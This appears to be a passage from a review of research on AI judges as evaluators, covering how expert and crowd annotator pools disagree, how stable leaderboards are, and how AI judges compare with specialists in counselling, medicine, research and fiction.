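So ordinary disagreement between individuals could produce as many reversals as Jha found. The MT-Bench result also suggests this, since two pools of experts reversed each other about as often as experts and crowdworkers did. Jha could have checked this by regrouping MultiPref's annotators into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If the mixed pairs reversed each other just as often, expertise would have little to do with the reversals.

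Jha also reports that the pools disagreed about equally often regardless of how far apart the two models were in quality. The disagreement rate was 48.1% in the third of comparisons where the models were closest, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the third where they were furthest apart. This is surprising, because Zheng and colleagues found much higher agreement on MT-Bench when one model was clearly better. MultiPref's six models may be too similar to show the effect, since their win rates span only about 20 percentage points. The three disagreement rates also average about 50%, which matches only the last rule in the table, the one that changed the ranking, so the rates might not be so similar under a different rule.

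### Why a small leaderboard hides the disagreement

Like an AI judge's random errors, disagreements between two pools can cancel out over many comparisons. Suppose two pools judge three models, X, Y and Z, with 100 prompts for each pair of models and no ties:

| Pair | Experts' choices | Crowd's choices | Experts choose the first model, crowd the second | Experts choose the second model, crowd the first |
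|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 65 to 35 | 62 to 38 | 14 | 11 |
| X and Z | 75 to 25 | 78 to 22 | 10 | 13 |
| Y and Z | 60 to 40 | 58 to 42 | 15 | 13 |

The experts and the crowd pick opposite winners on 76 of the 300 comparisons, or about one in four. But both rank X first, Y second and Z third, with win rates of 70%, 47.5% and 32.5% from the experts and 70%, 48% and 32% from the crowd. The rankings match because nearly every disagreement in one direction is offset by one in the other.

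If experts had instead chosen Y and the crowd Z in all 28 disagreements about Y and Z, the crowd would prefer Z by 68 to 32. Z would then rank above Y, even though the number of disagreements would be the same.

Whether changing the pool changes the ranking also depends on how close the models' win rates are. If a fourth model had a win rate of 47.8% with both pools, it would rank above Y with the experts and below Y with the crowd. Jha applies this reasoning to MultiPref, where changing the pool moved the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9). If the pools had the same preferences, chance alone would produce shifts of roughly one point, assuming that each model appeared in about a third of the comparisons. So there is probably a small but real difference between the pools.

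Two adjacent models on the leaderboard swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The gaps on the MultiPref leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, but kept their order.

Before running the leaderboard analysis, Jha wrote down a rule for accepting that the pool made no difference. Kendall's tau and the lower end of its confidence interval both had to be above 0.9. Tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they order every pair of models the same way, 0 if they disagree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. It was 1 on both datasets, but the intervals went down to 0.867 on MultiPref and 0.733 on MT-Bench. With six models, those values mean one and two reversed pairs. By Jha's rule, the study did not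 establish that rankings stay the same.

Jha estimates that changing the pool would change at least one model's rank 28% of the time on a leaderboard of six, 86% of the time on a leaderboard of ten, and almost always on a leaderboard of twenty. These estimates assume that the models are spaced evenly over the same range of win rates. Jha trusts them because resampling the real comparisons also gave 28% for six models, but that match looks like a coincidence, because the resampling used the real gaps between win rates, which are far from even. Putting the real gaps into Jha's formula gives about 60%, and the closest pair alone should account for 38%.

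Having more models in the same range makes the gaps between them smaller, so large leaderboards are still more likely to change. However, even a small reordering displaces at least one model. On Jha's assumptions, a new pool would reverse about 13 of the 190 pairs on a twenty-model leaderboard, and tau would still be around 0.86. That is good enough for a developer who wants to know roughly which models are best, but not for someone choosing between neighbouring models.

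Real leaderboards can have very small gaps at the top. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough on Chatbot Arena, compared with 92 of 3,355 on MT-Bench. They suggest MT-Bench's ranking is harder to change because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but it also compares only six models, which differ widely in quality, and that alone could explain much of the result.

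AI judges can also disagree on single items while agreeing on rankings. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three AI judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Their agreement on single pass-or-fail verdicts was lower, with a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.64. Most of the differences in ranking were swaps between models with close scores.

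But a judge whose preferences differ from people's can misrank models even on a small leaderboard. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges compare nine models on 4,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, then checked the results against visitors' votes. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, low-cost models from Anthropic and Google, each produced a ranking with a tau of 0.89 against the voters' ranking. OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17, ordering 15 of the 36 pairs of models differently from the voters. Luna favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did, so its disagreements with them did not cancel out.

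### Which pool the AI judges match

AI judges usually pick a winner even when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge did so on 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of those they agreed on. Jha tested which annotators three AI judges agree with when the annotators are divided. The judges were two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 and one of Google's Gemma 4, all open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons on the annotators' five-point scale, with each pair of responses shown in both orders.

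The main results cover only comparisons on which the judge didn't reverse its choice when the order changed:

| Judge | Comparisons kept | Matches experts | Matches crowd | Lean toward the crowd, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

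All three intervals exclude zero. On comparisons where the pools disagreed, the first Qwen judge matched the crowd 46.3% of the time, the experts 34.0% of the time, and neither on the rest. The other Qwen judge matched the crowd 40.6% of the time and the experts 32.7%, while Gemma matched the crowd 39.5% of the time and the experts 33.3%.

Jha had pre-registered a different method, which uses all the comparisons and takes the midpoint of each judge's two verdicts. With that method, the leans toward the crowd are 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, in the same order as the table, and two of the three intervals touch zero. These estimates are smaller and less certain than the headline figures.

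Jha nevertheless reports that all three judges passed the pre-registered test, which had conditions on agreement and "erasure". Agreement here means the difference between how often a judge matches the experts and how often it matches the crowd. Jha doesn't define erasure or give a formula for it. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) uses the word for collapsing annotators' diverse judgments into a consensus. Jha may have meant something related, such as how often a judge's verdict overrides each pool's preference.

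The missing definition matters because two judges passed partly on erasure differences of 2.3 and 2.8 points. Jha calls the test "conjunctive", which would normally mean that a judge must meet both conditions. But Jha also says that the judges whose agreement intervals touch zero passed because of erasure, which makes sense only if one condition can be enough. Jha plans to release the rules after a journal or conference accepts the paper. Until then, the agreement figures are safer to rely on.

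Qwen3.6-27B also failed at first. On half as many comparisons, it leaned 3.2 points toward the crowd, with an interval from 7.3 points toward the crowd to 1.2 toward the experts. Jha then enlarged the sample to match the first judge's, and the model passed. Jha discloses this, but extending a test after a failure makes a pass by chance more likely. Because Jha compared all three judges with the same pool of human labels, any quirk in those labels could affect all three results.

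The way Jha chose the sample may also have made the lean look larger. A judge can match one pool more than the other only on comparisons where the pools gave different labels. If the table and the side-taking figures cover the same comparisons, the pools must have disagreed on 56% to 66% of them, depending on the judge. In the full dataset they disagreed on 37% to 50%, depending on how one settles split pools. Jha calls the sample stratified but doesn't explain how, so it may contain a larger share of disagreements than the full dataset.

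### Answer order and output format

The judges' inconsistency was much more obvious than their lean. When Jha swapped the order of the responses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reversed its choice on 44.6% of comparisons, Qwen3.6-27B on 24.5% and Gemma on 23.7%. The judges Han and Kim tested were steadier, giving the same verdict in both orders on 79% to 89% of conversations, though they judged different responses under different instructions.

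Jha also had one judge give its verdicts in two formats, changing nothing else. The model wrote its verdict either inside a short block of JSON, a standard format for structured data, or on its own. The verdicts in the two formats matched on 47.2% of 500 comparisons. The changes included 146 verdicts that moved from A to B and only 3 that moved from B to A.

To find the cause, Jha supplied the surrounding JSON text in advance and recorded the verdict to which the model assigned the highest probability. These verdicts matched the original JSON verdicts 94.6% of the time, so the surrounding text seems to have changed the judgment, even though it contained nothing about the responses.

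Jha concludes that order and format affect a judge's verdicts more than the choice of pool affects its measured agreement. The figures aren't directly comparable, because changing the pool changes only the labels that the verdicts are compared with. A more useful check, which Jha does not report, would be whether the lean toward the crowd persists when the format changes. If half of a judge's verdicts can change, a lean of 3 or 4 points could disappear or reverse.

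### Could judges inherit a crowd leaning?

Jha first thought that random errors in the judges' verdicts were hiding part of their lean toward the crowd. If so, more consistent judges should have leaned further, but they leaned less. Jha dropped the explanation and calls this pattern the best available clue to the cause of the lean. The clue isn't strong, because Gemma and the smaller Qwen model were almost equally consistent and the leans come from different subsets of comparisons. The pattern also disappears under the pre-registered method, where the least consistent judge has a lean of 2.6 points and the other two have 4.3 and 2.2.

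Jha also suggests, but does not test, that AI judges may pick up some of their preferences in post-training, the stage in which developers use preference labels and other feedback to turn a text predictor into an assistant. If most of those labels come from paid crowdworkers, a model might learn what crowdworkers like and later judge by that standard.

This is plausible but hard to check from outside. Jha doesn't know what preference data went into any of the three judges. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites an analysis showing that the developers of major models almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Many preference labels now come from other AI models, so the judges could also have picked up a crowd leaning indirectly, or the leaning could have come from something other than a crowd.

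It is also unclear what preferences a crowd would share. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, analysed 10,794 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena on creative and everyday requests. They had a language model list possible reasons for preferring each response, and found that the reasons for preferring winning responses did not form a separate group from those for preferring losing ones. Some visitors wanted detail and others wanted a short answer. These visitors were not paid crowdworkers, but the result makes it less likely that a model could learn a shared crowd taste on such requests.

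The lean may have a simpler explanation. Crowdworkers and AI judges may respond to the same visible features, such as length, which mattered more to Wu and Aji's crowdworkers than factual errors did. Or the crowd's labels may be easier to predict. If two crowdworkers agree with each other more often than two experts do, a competent judge will tend to match the crowd more often, even if its standards are no closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. Jha reports how often the experts disagreed with each other but not how often the crowdworkers did.

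On about 265 comparisons, both pools were unanimous but chose opposite winners. These comparisons would help rule out the second explanation, because neither pool's label depends on how a split vote is settled. A judge that really leans toward the crowd should agree with it on more than half of them. But with so few comparisons, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a weak lean reliably.

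Researchers could test whether post-training is responsible for a model's lean by measuring the lean before and after it. If the lean is already there beforehand, the preference labels can't be its only source. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same MultiPref comparisons, one with the experts' labels and one with the crowd's, and have both judge new comparisons that experts and crowdworkers had also labelled. If the inheritance hypothesis is right, each copy should lean toward the group whose labels it was trained on. The two sets of labels would need to be equally consistent, because a model trained on noisier labels could be a worse judge for that reason alone.

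Such an experiment wouldn't need a large model. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for reducing annotators' biases during preference training, used MultiPref with models as small as half a billion parameters. The paper also points out that preference data can show how annotators' biases differ, but not a bias that they all share. Training on each pool could therefore show where a judge's leaning came from, but not which pool was right.

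## AI judges against specialists in health and science

The MultiPref annotators judged general chat responses, where a degree is often little help. Four studies tested AI judges on material where training should matter more. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional support, and *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) studied medical advice in Rwanda. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) used long research reports, and *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used proposals for new research.

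| Material | Experts | What the experts did | What the AI judges did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Two people from a university's professional counselling programme | Rated each response singly | Rated each response singly |
| Medical advice | Six general practitioners from a Rwandan hospital | Rated each response singly, then discussed large differences | Rated each response singly |
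| Research reports | Five people with postgraduate degrees, four in computer science and one in mathematics | Ranked three reports | Scored each report singly |
| Research ideas | 105 active computer science researchers | Chose between two proposals | Chose between two proposals |

Only the study of research ideas collected preference labels from both AI judges and specialists. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators showed that rating items one at a time is an imperfect substitute for choosing between them directly.

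### Agreement with an average expert

Chi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Raters then looked for nine behaviours in each response. They recorded whether each behaviour was present and, if so, how strong it was on a scale from 1 to 4. The nine behaviours fall into three groups:

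- Soothe covers comfort, such as calling the user's feelings understandable, calming them down or affirming their worth.
- Reframe covers other ways of seeing the situation, including explanations of why the user feels this way and gentle doubts about their moral view of it.
- Endorse covers agreement with the user's account of what caused the problem or who is to blame, as well as language that intensifies the emotion.

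Suppose someone writes that a friend cancelled dinner because she is selfish. Replying that this sounds disappointing would soothe the writer. Suggesting that the friend may have been exhausted would reframe the cancellation, and agreeing that the friend thinks only of herself would endorse the writer's judgment.

The AI judges were Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The two experts rated 60 of the responses without knowing the assigned role or the judges' scores. The kappas below give larger disagreements more weight.

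| Raters | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen and the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On Endorse, both judges agreed with the experts' average much more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the judges outperformed the experts. An average, like a majority vote, is easier to agree with than one person.

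A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a third expert agreed with each of the other two as well as they agreed with each other, and all three used the scale in the same way. If r is the agreement between any two of them, the third expert's agreement with the average of the others would be about

4r / (3 + r)

That gives 0.84 for Soothe, 0.75 for Reframe and 0.47 for Endorse. By this standard, the AI judges were clearly worse than another expert at rating comfort and slightly worse at rating reframing. They still look better on Endorse. But with only two experts and 60 responses, the experts' kappa of 0.40 has an interval from 0.04 to 0.64, so the third expert's figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.70.

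The choice of responses probably helped the judges too. Endorsement was fairly rare, so Chi and colleagues used Qwen's scores to pick responses that ranged from low to high on Endorse. Raters agree more easily on a set with clear extremes than on a typical set, where most responses are similar.

### What lay raters noticed

Chi and colleagues also recruited 94 adults in the United States through Prolific. Each read one post and its three responses, then rated the responses on a simplified version of the same nine behaviours. About three people rated each response.

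These lay raters agreed little with one another. Their reliability, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect, was 0.29 for Soothe, 0.27 for Reframe and 0.08 for Endorse. Their averages did better:

| Raters | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay average and the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay average and Qwen | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and Claude | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

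The 0.41 for Endorse is surprisingly high, because if individual reliability is 0.08, the average of three raters could correlate at most about 0.45 with even a perfect measure of what lay people as a group perceive. This suggests that lay raters noticed much the same things as the experts but made many random errors, and that the average of twenty lay raters might have come close to the experts. The reliability estimate is too uncertain to confirm this, with an interval from just below zero to 0.19.

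The AI judges were much closer to the experts than to the lay raters, whereas the judges in Jha's study were slightly closer to the crowd. Part of the difference arises because the lay raters' average is noisy, which lowers its agreement with any other ratings. The comparisons with lay raters also cover about 90 responses, including 30 that the experts didn't rate.

Chi and colleagues emphasise that lay people miss endorsement. By majority vote, lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked as present, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way. They rarely reported endorsement that the experts agreed was absent. But they also detected only 67% of the instances of reframing. The study therefore shows that lay raters miss many instances of both, but it does not show that endorsement is harder for them to spot than reframing.

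The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, with averages of 2.73 for no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. But the friend's responses contained more endorsement and less reframing than the therapist's. Chi and colleagues conclude that evaluations based on preferences miss some problems, because people can like a response without noticing that it reinforces a one-sided view of events.

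That is plausible, but the experts rated behaviours, not helpfulness, so they might have found the friend and the therapist equally helpful too. Chi and colleagues also acknowledge that endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has treated the user unfairly. And the AI judges had a detailed checklist. If they had only had to pick the better response, they might have ignored endorsement as the lay raters did. Their success is good evidence that AI judges can find a behaviour when told to look for it, but little evidence of how they would weigh that behaviour in a preference label.

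### Experts who disagree about research ideas

Chen and colleagues asked researchers which of two AI-written research proposals they preferred, and collected more than 6,000 comparisons. The study gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of the papers cited by a published paper, and had each system propose a new project from them. Researchers in the relevant area then chose the better proposal overall and on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity, without knowing which systems had written the two. They could also call a tie or call both bad.

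Fourteen AI judges faced the same choices. Their agreement with the experts on overall quality ranged from 59.5% (OpenAI's GPT-4o) to 72.6% (Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview), with ties earning half credit. Most judges scored between 62% and 66%, while random guessing would have scored 50.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't yet reliably reproduce expert preferences in this field.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. When at least two judged the same material, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, less often than even the weakest AI judge agreed with them.

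These results don't show that the judges beat a second expert. If two experts agree on 56.8% of pairs, even a judge that always picked the more popular proposal would match a single expert on at most about 68%, because 0.68² + 0.32² ≈ 0.568. Gemini's 72.6% is above that limit, so the two figures can't be measuring quite the same thing. Perhaps the pairs with several expert labels were harder than the rest, or the two calculations treated ties differently.

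Chen and colleagues also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 between experts, but given the share of ties they report, 56.8% agreement would correspond to an alpha of at most about 0.4. Without a consistent figure for expert agreement, it's impossible to tell how much of the judges' shortfall comes from the judges themselves rather than from expert disagreement.

Swapping the order of the proposals changed a fair number of verdicts. In a test on 500 comparisons, ten of eleven judges gave the same verdict in both orders between 70.6% and 92.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so only 45.0% of the time. Among the ten, more consistent judges weren't reliably more accurate. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was the most consistent, at 92.5%, but DeepSeek V3.2, at 71.3%, matched the experts just as often.

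Judges favoured longer proposals only slightly more than the experts did. In comparisons between systems of similar strength, judges chose the longer proposal as better overall 58.9% of the time when they picked a winner, and experts chose it 55.8% of the time. On feasibility, the judges showed almost no preference for length, choosing the longer proposal 50.9% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the experts. An excessive preference for length therefore can't explain why the judges did worst on feasibility, where their accuracy ranged from 54.9% to 64.6%.

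### Matching clinicians on average

The Rwandan study tested whether AI judges give the same scores as local doctors. Its human ratings came from an earlier project, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which compared medical advice from five language models with advice from local clinicians. Rwandan community health workers wrote the questions that the models and clinicians answered. The dataset is in English and Kinyarwanda, the national language.

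Six doctors with three to five years of experience rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, omission of important information, likelihood of harm, understanding of the local context and potential for demographic bias. Two doctors scored each answer independently. If their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with a third doctor until the gap closed. The doctors' final scores are therefore closer to a local consensus than to independent opinions. Williams and colleagues give the sample size as 524 query-response pairs but also mention about 3,000 responses, which would fit six answers to each of 524 questions.

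Williams and colleagues gave five AI judges the full list of criteria, four examples of human scores and an instruction to ignore length. For each criterion, they estimated each judge's average score and the doctors' average score. They counted a judge as equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that its average was within 0.2 points of the doctors'. They called a judge lenient if its average was almost certainly above that range and harsh if it was almost certainly below. They recorded anything else as inconclusive.

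Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with scores equivalent to the doctors' on 4 of the 11 criteria. MedGemma, Google's medical model, had equivalent scores on 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS on none. The paper gives both 1 and 2 as the figure for GPT-5. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on 8 criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on 8.

This test is useful for reporting an average safety score, but it is a poor guide to preferences. Suppose doctors give one answer a 5 and another a 3, while a judge gives them a 3 and a 5. The averages are identical, so the judge passes, even though it ranks the worse answer higher. A second judge that gives them a 4 and a 2 fails because it is a point too harsh, but it puts the answers in the right order. GPT-5's harshness might therefore have no effect on its preference labels, and Claude's four matches don't guarantee that its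 labels are good.

Agreement on single answers is more informative. Pairs of doctors had an average kappa of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for pairs of one doctor and one AI judge. The doctors had discussed their largest disagreements, which the judges had no chance to do. The judges agreed with doctors less than other doctors did, but the gap was smaller than the score of 4 out of 11 suggests. The AI judges agreed with each other much more, with an average kappa of 0.53.

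Every judge clearly failed on only one criterion, demographic bias, which measures how well an answer avoids bias based on characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity or income. The doctors found some bias in the answers, but the judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. Unlike GPT-5's general harshness, this failure would also ruin preference labels, because identical scores don't show which of two answers is more biased.

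Williams and colleagues also combined the judges into juries by averaging their scores. The best jury reached equivalence on 5 criteria, but the researchers chose its weights to fit the same doctors' scores they tested it against, so it would probably do worse on new answers. A jury with equal weights reached equivalence on only 1. No weighting could have fixed the scores for demographic bias, since all the judges made the same mistake.

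The doctors had preferences that an AI judge perhaps shouldn't copy. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as large for answers written by other clinicians as for answers written by AI models. The clinicians' answers may have been better suited to Rwandan practice, or the doctors may have recognised and favoured a familiar style. If they were favouring a familiar style, some of the AI judges' apparent errors were improvements on the doctors' scores. Williams and colleagues similarly say that, without an independent standard of correctness, they can't tell whether a judge that disagrees with doctors is wrong.

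The project paid doctors about $9.17 per response, roughly 75 times the cost of Claude, the most expensive AI judge, at about $0.12. These figures leave out the cost of having doctors check which criteria the judge can handle. Having doctors rate even one response in twenty would cost almost four times as much as having Claude rate them all.

### From random questions to the annotator's own

An expert in a field may not know much about a particular question in it. Hwang and colleagues tested whether an AI judge agrees more with people who know the exact subject. They used reports by deep research systems, which search the scientific literature and write long answers with citations.

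Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each report on four measures: how many of the necessary points it covered, what share of its paragraphs were relevant, how many of its claims had full support from their citations, and how many of its citations supported the claims beside them. A report's overall score was the average of the four. Annotators read three reports on the same question and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers converted each ranking into three pairs and checked whether the annotator preferred the report with the higher AI score. They treated close AI scores as ties.

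| Questions | Pairs | Agreement on overall preference | Agreement on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 600 | 51.6% | Not collected |
| Chosen by annotators from their own field | 60 | 65.0% | 43.3% |
| Written by annotators about their own research topics | 75 | 57.3% | 54.7% |

The last column compares the judge's relevance scores with the annotators' markings of irrelevant passages. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert, someone who knows the field but not the exact topic, and that it can't yet reproduce a deep expert's judgment. On relevance, though, the judge agreed more with the deep experts.

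The evidence for this conclusion is weak. With only 60 and 75 pairs, chance alone would often produce a larger drop than the one from 65.0% to 57.3%, and the pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 20 and 25 rankings. The rise in agreement on relevance is also doubtful, because a rank correlation between the same scores hardly changed, going from 0.26 to 0.23.

The rise from 51.6% to 65.0% may have nothing to do with expertise. For the random questions, annotators only ranked the reports, but for questions from their own field, they first marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage and checked citations. Spending about 40 extra minutes on the same criteria as the AI judge could easily have brought their preferences closer to its scores.

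Hwang and colleagues also had to replace one system, Elicit, for the questions that annotators wrote, because they could no longer access it. Elicit had caused many of the disagreements on the random questions, possibly because the researchers had reformatted its reports. Without Elicit, agreement on the random questions was 58.9%, slightly higher than on the questions that annotators wrote.

Agreement depended far more on which systems were compared than on how close the annotators were to the subject. On random questions, the judge agreed with annotators on 83.7% of pairs from the two most different systems and 43.4% of pairs from two of the best. Agreement between annotators also fell, from 73.1% to 55.3%. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on MT-Bench.

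A follow-up gives better evidence that closeness to the question matters, but only for how people respond to the judge, not for how often they agree with it. Annotators reviewed 151 disagreements with the judge about relevance and saw its reasons where these were available. They insisted on their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, whether the questions were their own or from their field. They were more willing to switch to the judge's answer on questions from their field, and more often called the disagreement subjective on their own questions. Hwang and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test treats all 151 decisions as independent even though they came from at most five people.

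Having annotators swap questions would separate the effect of expertise from the other changes. Each annotator could rank reports on their own questions and on other annotators' questions, using the same systems and instructions. If the AI judge agreed more with the other annotators than with the person who wrote the question, Hwang et al. would be right.

### Criteria, facts and local knowledge

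AI judges have agreed closely with human evaluators on some specialist tasks. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted an AI system's answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, using the same written framework as the doctors. The judge and the doctors agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, OpenAI's o3-mini scored clinical summaries with an established questionnaire and reached a reliability of 0.82 with human evaluators. In both studies, the judge rated each text on its own rather than choosing between texts.

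How specific the written criteria are may matter more than whether the judge has them, since the judges in Rwanda had written criteria too. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's HealthBench, in which doctors wrote separate criteria for each case and the judge only had to determine whether the answer met each one. They report that GPT-4.1 matched doctors there on all 34 criteria evaluated. Checking whether an answer gives the right dose takes less judgment than rating its agreement with medical consensus from 1 to 5, because the doctor who wrote the criterion has already specified the dose.

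Experts can't always write down what they care about. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts had described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising. The study also used a small model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and edited the criteria into the model. A strong judge that reads the criteria as instructions might use them better.

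It also helps to ask people and the judge the same question. In the study of research reports, the judge's coverage scores matched annotators' overall preferences on only 25% of pairs from the annotators' own fields. Agreement rose to 58% when Hwang and colleagues compared the same scores with the annotators' ratings of coverage, so much of the apparent error in the first comparison came from comparing coverage with overall preference.

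AI judges and people can disagree even about facts that anyone can check. Fifteen AI researchers examined 80 claims from the reports alongside excerpts from the cited sources. They agreed with the AI judge on 69% of decisions about whether a claim was fully supported, which is modest for a yes-or-no question. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Unclear claims from Elicit caused some of the disagreement, and agreement rose to 75% without them. But a judge that consistently accepts too many claims would favour reports that overstate their evidence.

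Feasibility is much harder to check, because nobody knows whether a proposed experiment would work until someone tries it. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI judges miss proposals that sound plausible but have weak methods. Their experts also agreed with each other least on feasibility, though only by about three percentage points less than on overall quality. Some of the judges' low accuracy may therefore come from the experts' labels. Researchers could test this by carrying out a few of the proposed projects or, more cheaply, by planting a known flaw in otherwise sound proposals and checking whether the experts and the AI judges notice it.

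Lack of local knowledge doesn't fully explain the judges' failure on demographic bias in Rwanda. They didn't fail in the same way on understanding of the local context, which should depend even more on local knowledge. Switching from English to Kinyarwanda widened the gap between judge and doctors by 0.24 points for MedGemma but only 0.05 for Claude, and it narrowed the gap for GPT-OSS. The judges may instead have checked for openly prejudiced language and found none, while the doctors noticed advice that assumed a patient could afford a treatment or travel to a hospital.

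That explanation would be easy to test with the answers Williams and colleagues already have. Doctors could replace the general question about bias with specific ones for each case, such as whether the advice would work for a patient with no money for transport. If the AI judges then found the same problems as the doctors, the original criterion was too vague for them. If they still gave every answer full marks, better instructions probably wouldn't be enough.

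## How strongly AI judges and readers prefer one story over another

A preference label doesn't show how clearly a response won, so two judges can agree on most labels and still differ in how strongly they prefer the winners. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers and a group of AI judges assessed the same 60 pairs of short stories. One story in each pair came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The AI judges favoured the reasoning model in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes.

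### Sixty pairs of stories

The researchers took 20 premises from websites for writers, including one in which a dragon kidnaps a maid instead of a princess and comes home to find its treasure sorted. For each premise, they generated three pairs of stories of about 500 words each. Two pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 decided how long to reason in one pair ("auto") and reasoned about 1.5 times as long in the other ("high"). The third pair compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of reasoning training because R1 and V3 share a base model, whereas GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways.

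The researchers picked the readers from 70 applicants, all undergraduates in English and psychology. The readers saw the two stories side by side without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the better story overall and the better one for authenticity, empathy, engagement, narrative complexity and the power to provoke emotion. They couldn't declare a tie.

The AI judges rated each story separately, from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as the judges' overall preference. The ensemble consisted of five set-ups of three open-weight models, one for each quality. The researchers chose the set-ups that best matched earlier human ratings of 97 older stories, and the ensemble's ratings correlated at 0.644 with the human ones. They warn that this figure is probably too high because they used the same human ratings to choose the set-ups and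 to test them.

Each cell in this table shows the reasoning model's share of readers' votes, followed by its share of the judges' verdicts. A tied score counts as half a win for each story.

| | GPT-5 auto and GPT-4o | GPT-5 high and GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 and V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 55.7% / 95.0% | 52.1% / 97.5% | 47.9% / 62.5% |
| Provoking emotion | 70.7% / 100% | 62.9% / 97.5% | 61.4% / 85.0% |
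| Empathy | 68.6% / 100% | 69.3% / 87.5% | 52.9% / 75.0% |
| Engagement | 58.6% / 100% | 65.0% / 100% | 39.3% / 87.5% |
| Narrative complexity | 55.0% / 90.0% | 52.9% / 72.5% | 58.6% / 87.5% |
| Overall | 60.0% / 100% | 62.9% / 100% | 42.9% / 95.0% |

Readers leaned towards GPT-5 and away from R1, but neither lean is certain. The intervals for all three overall figures included 50% once the researchers allowed for differences between readers and between pairs.

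### Votes, pairs and majorities

The judges' 98.3% is a share of pairs (59 of 60), while the readers' 55.2% is a share of votes (232 of 420). If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, GPT-5 would get 60% of the votes but win 100% of the pairs.

A fairer comparison would count the pairs in which most readers chose the reasoning model. The paper doesn't give that number, but it can be worked out for DeepSeek. The judges chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and matched the readers' majority in only 6. Most readers must therefore have preferred R1 in 5 pairs if they agreed with the judges on the one pair where the judges chose V3, or in 7 if they disagreed. The judges thus preferred R1 in 95% of pairs and most readers did in 25% or 35%, a wider gap than the vote count suggests.

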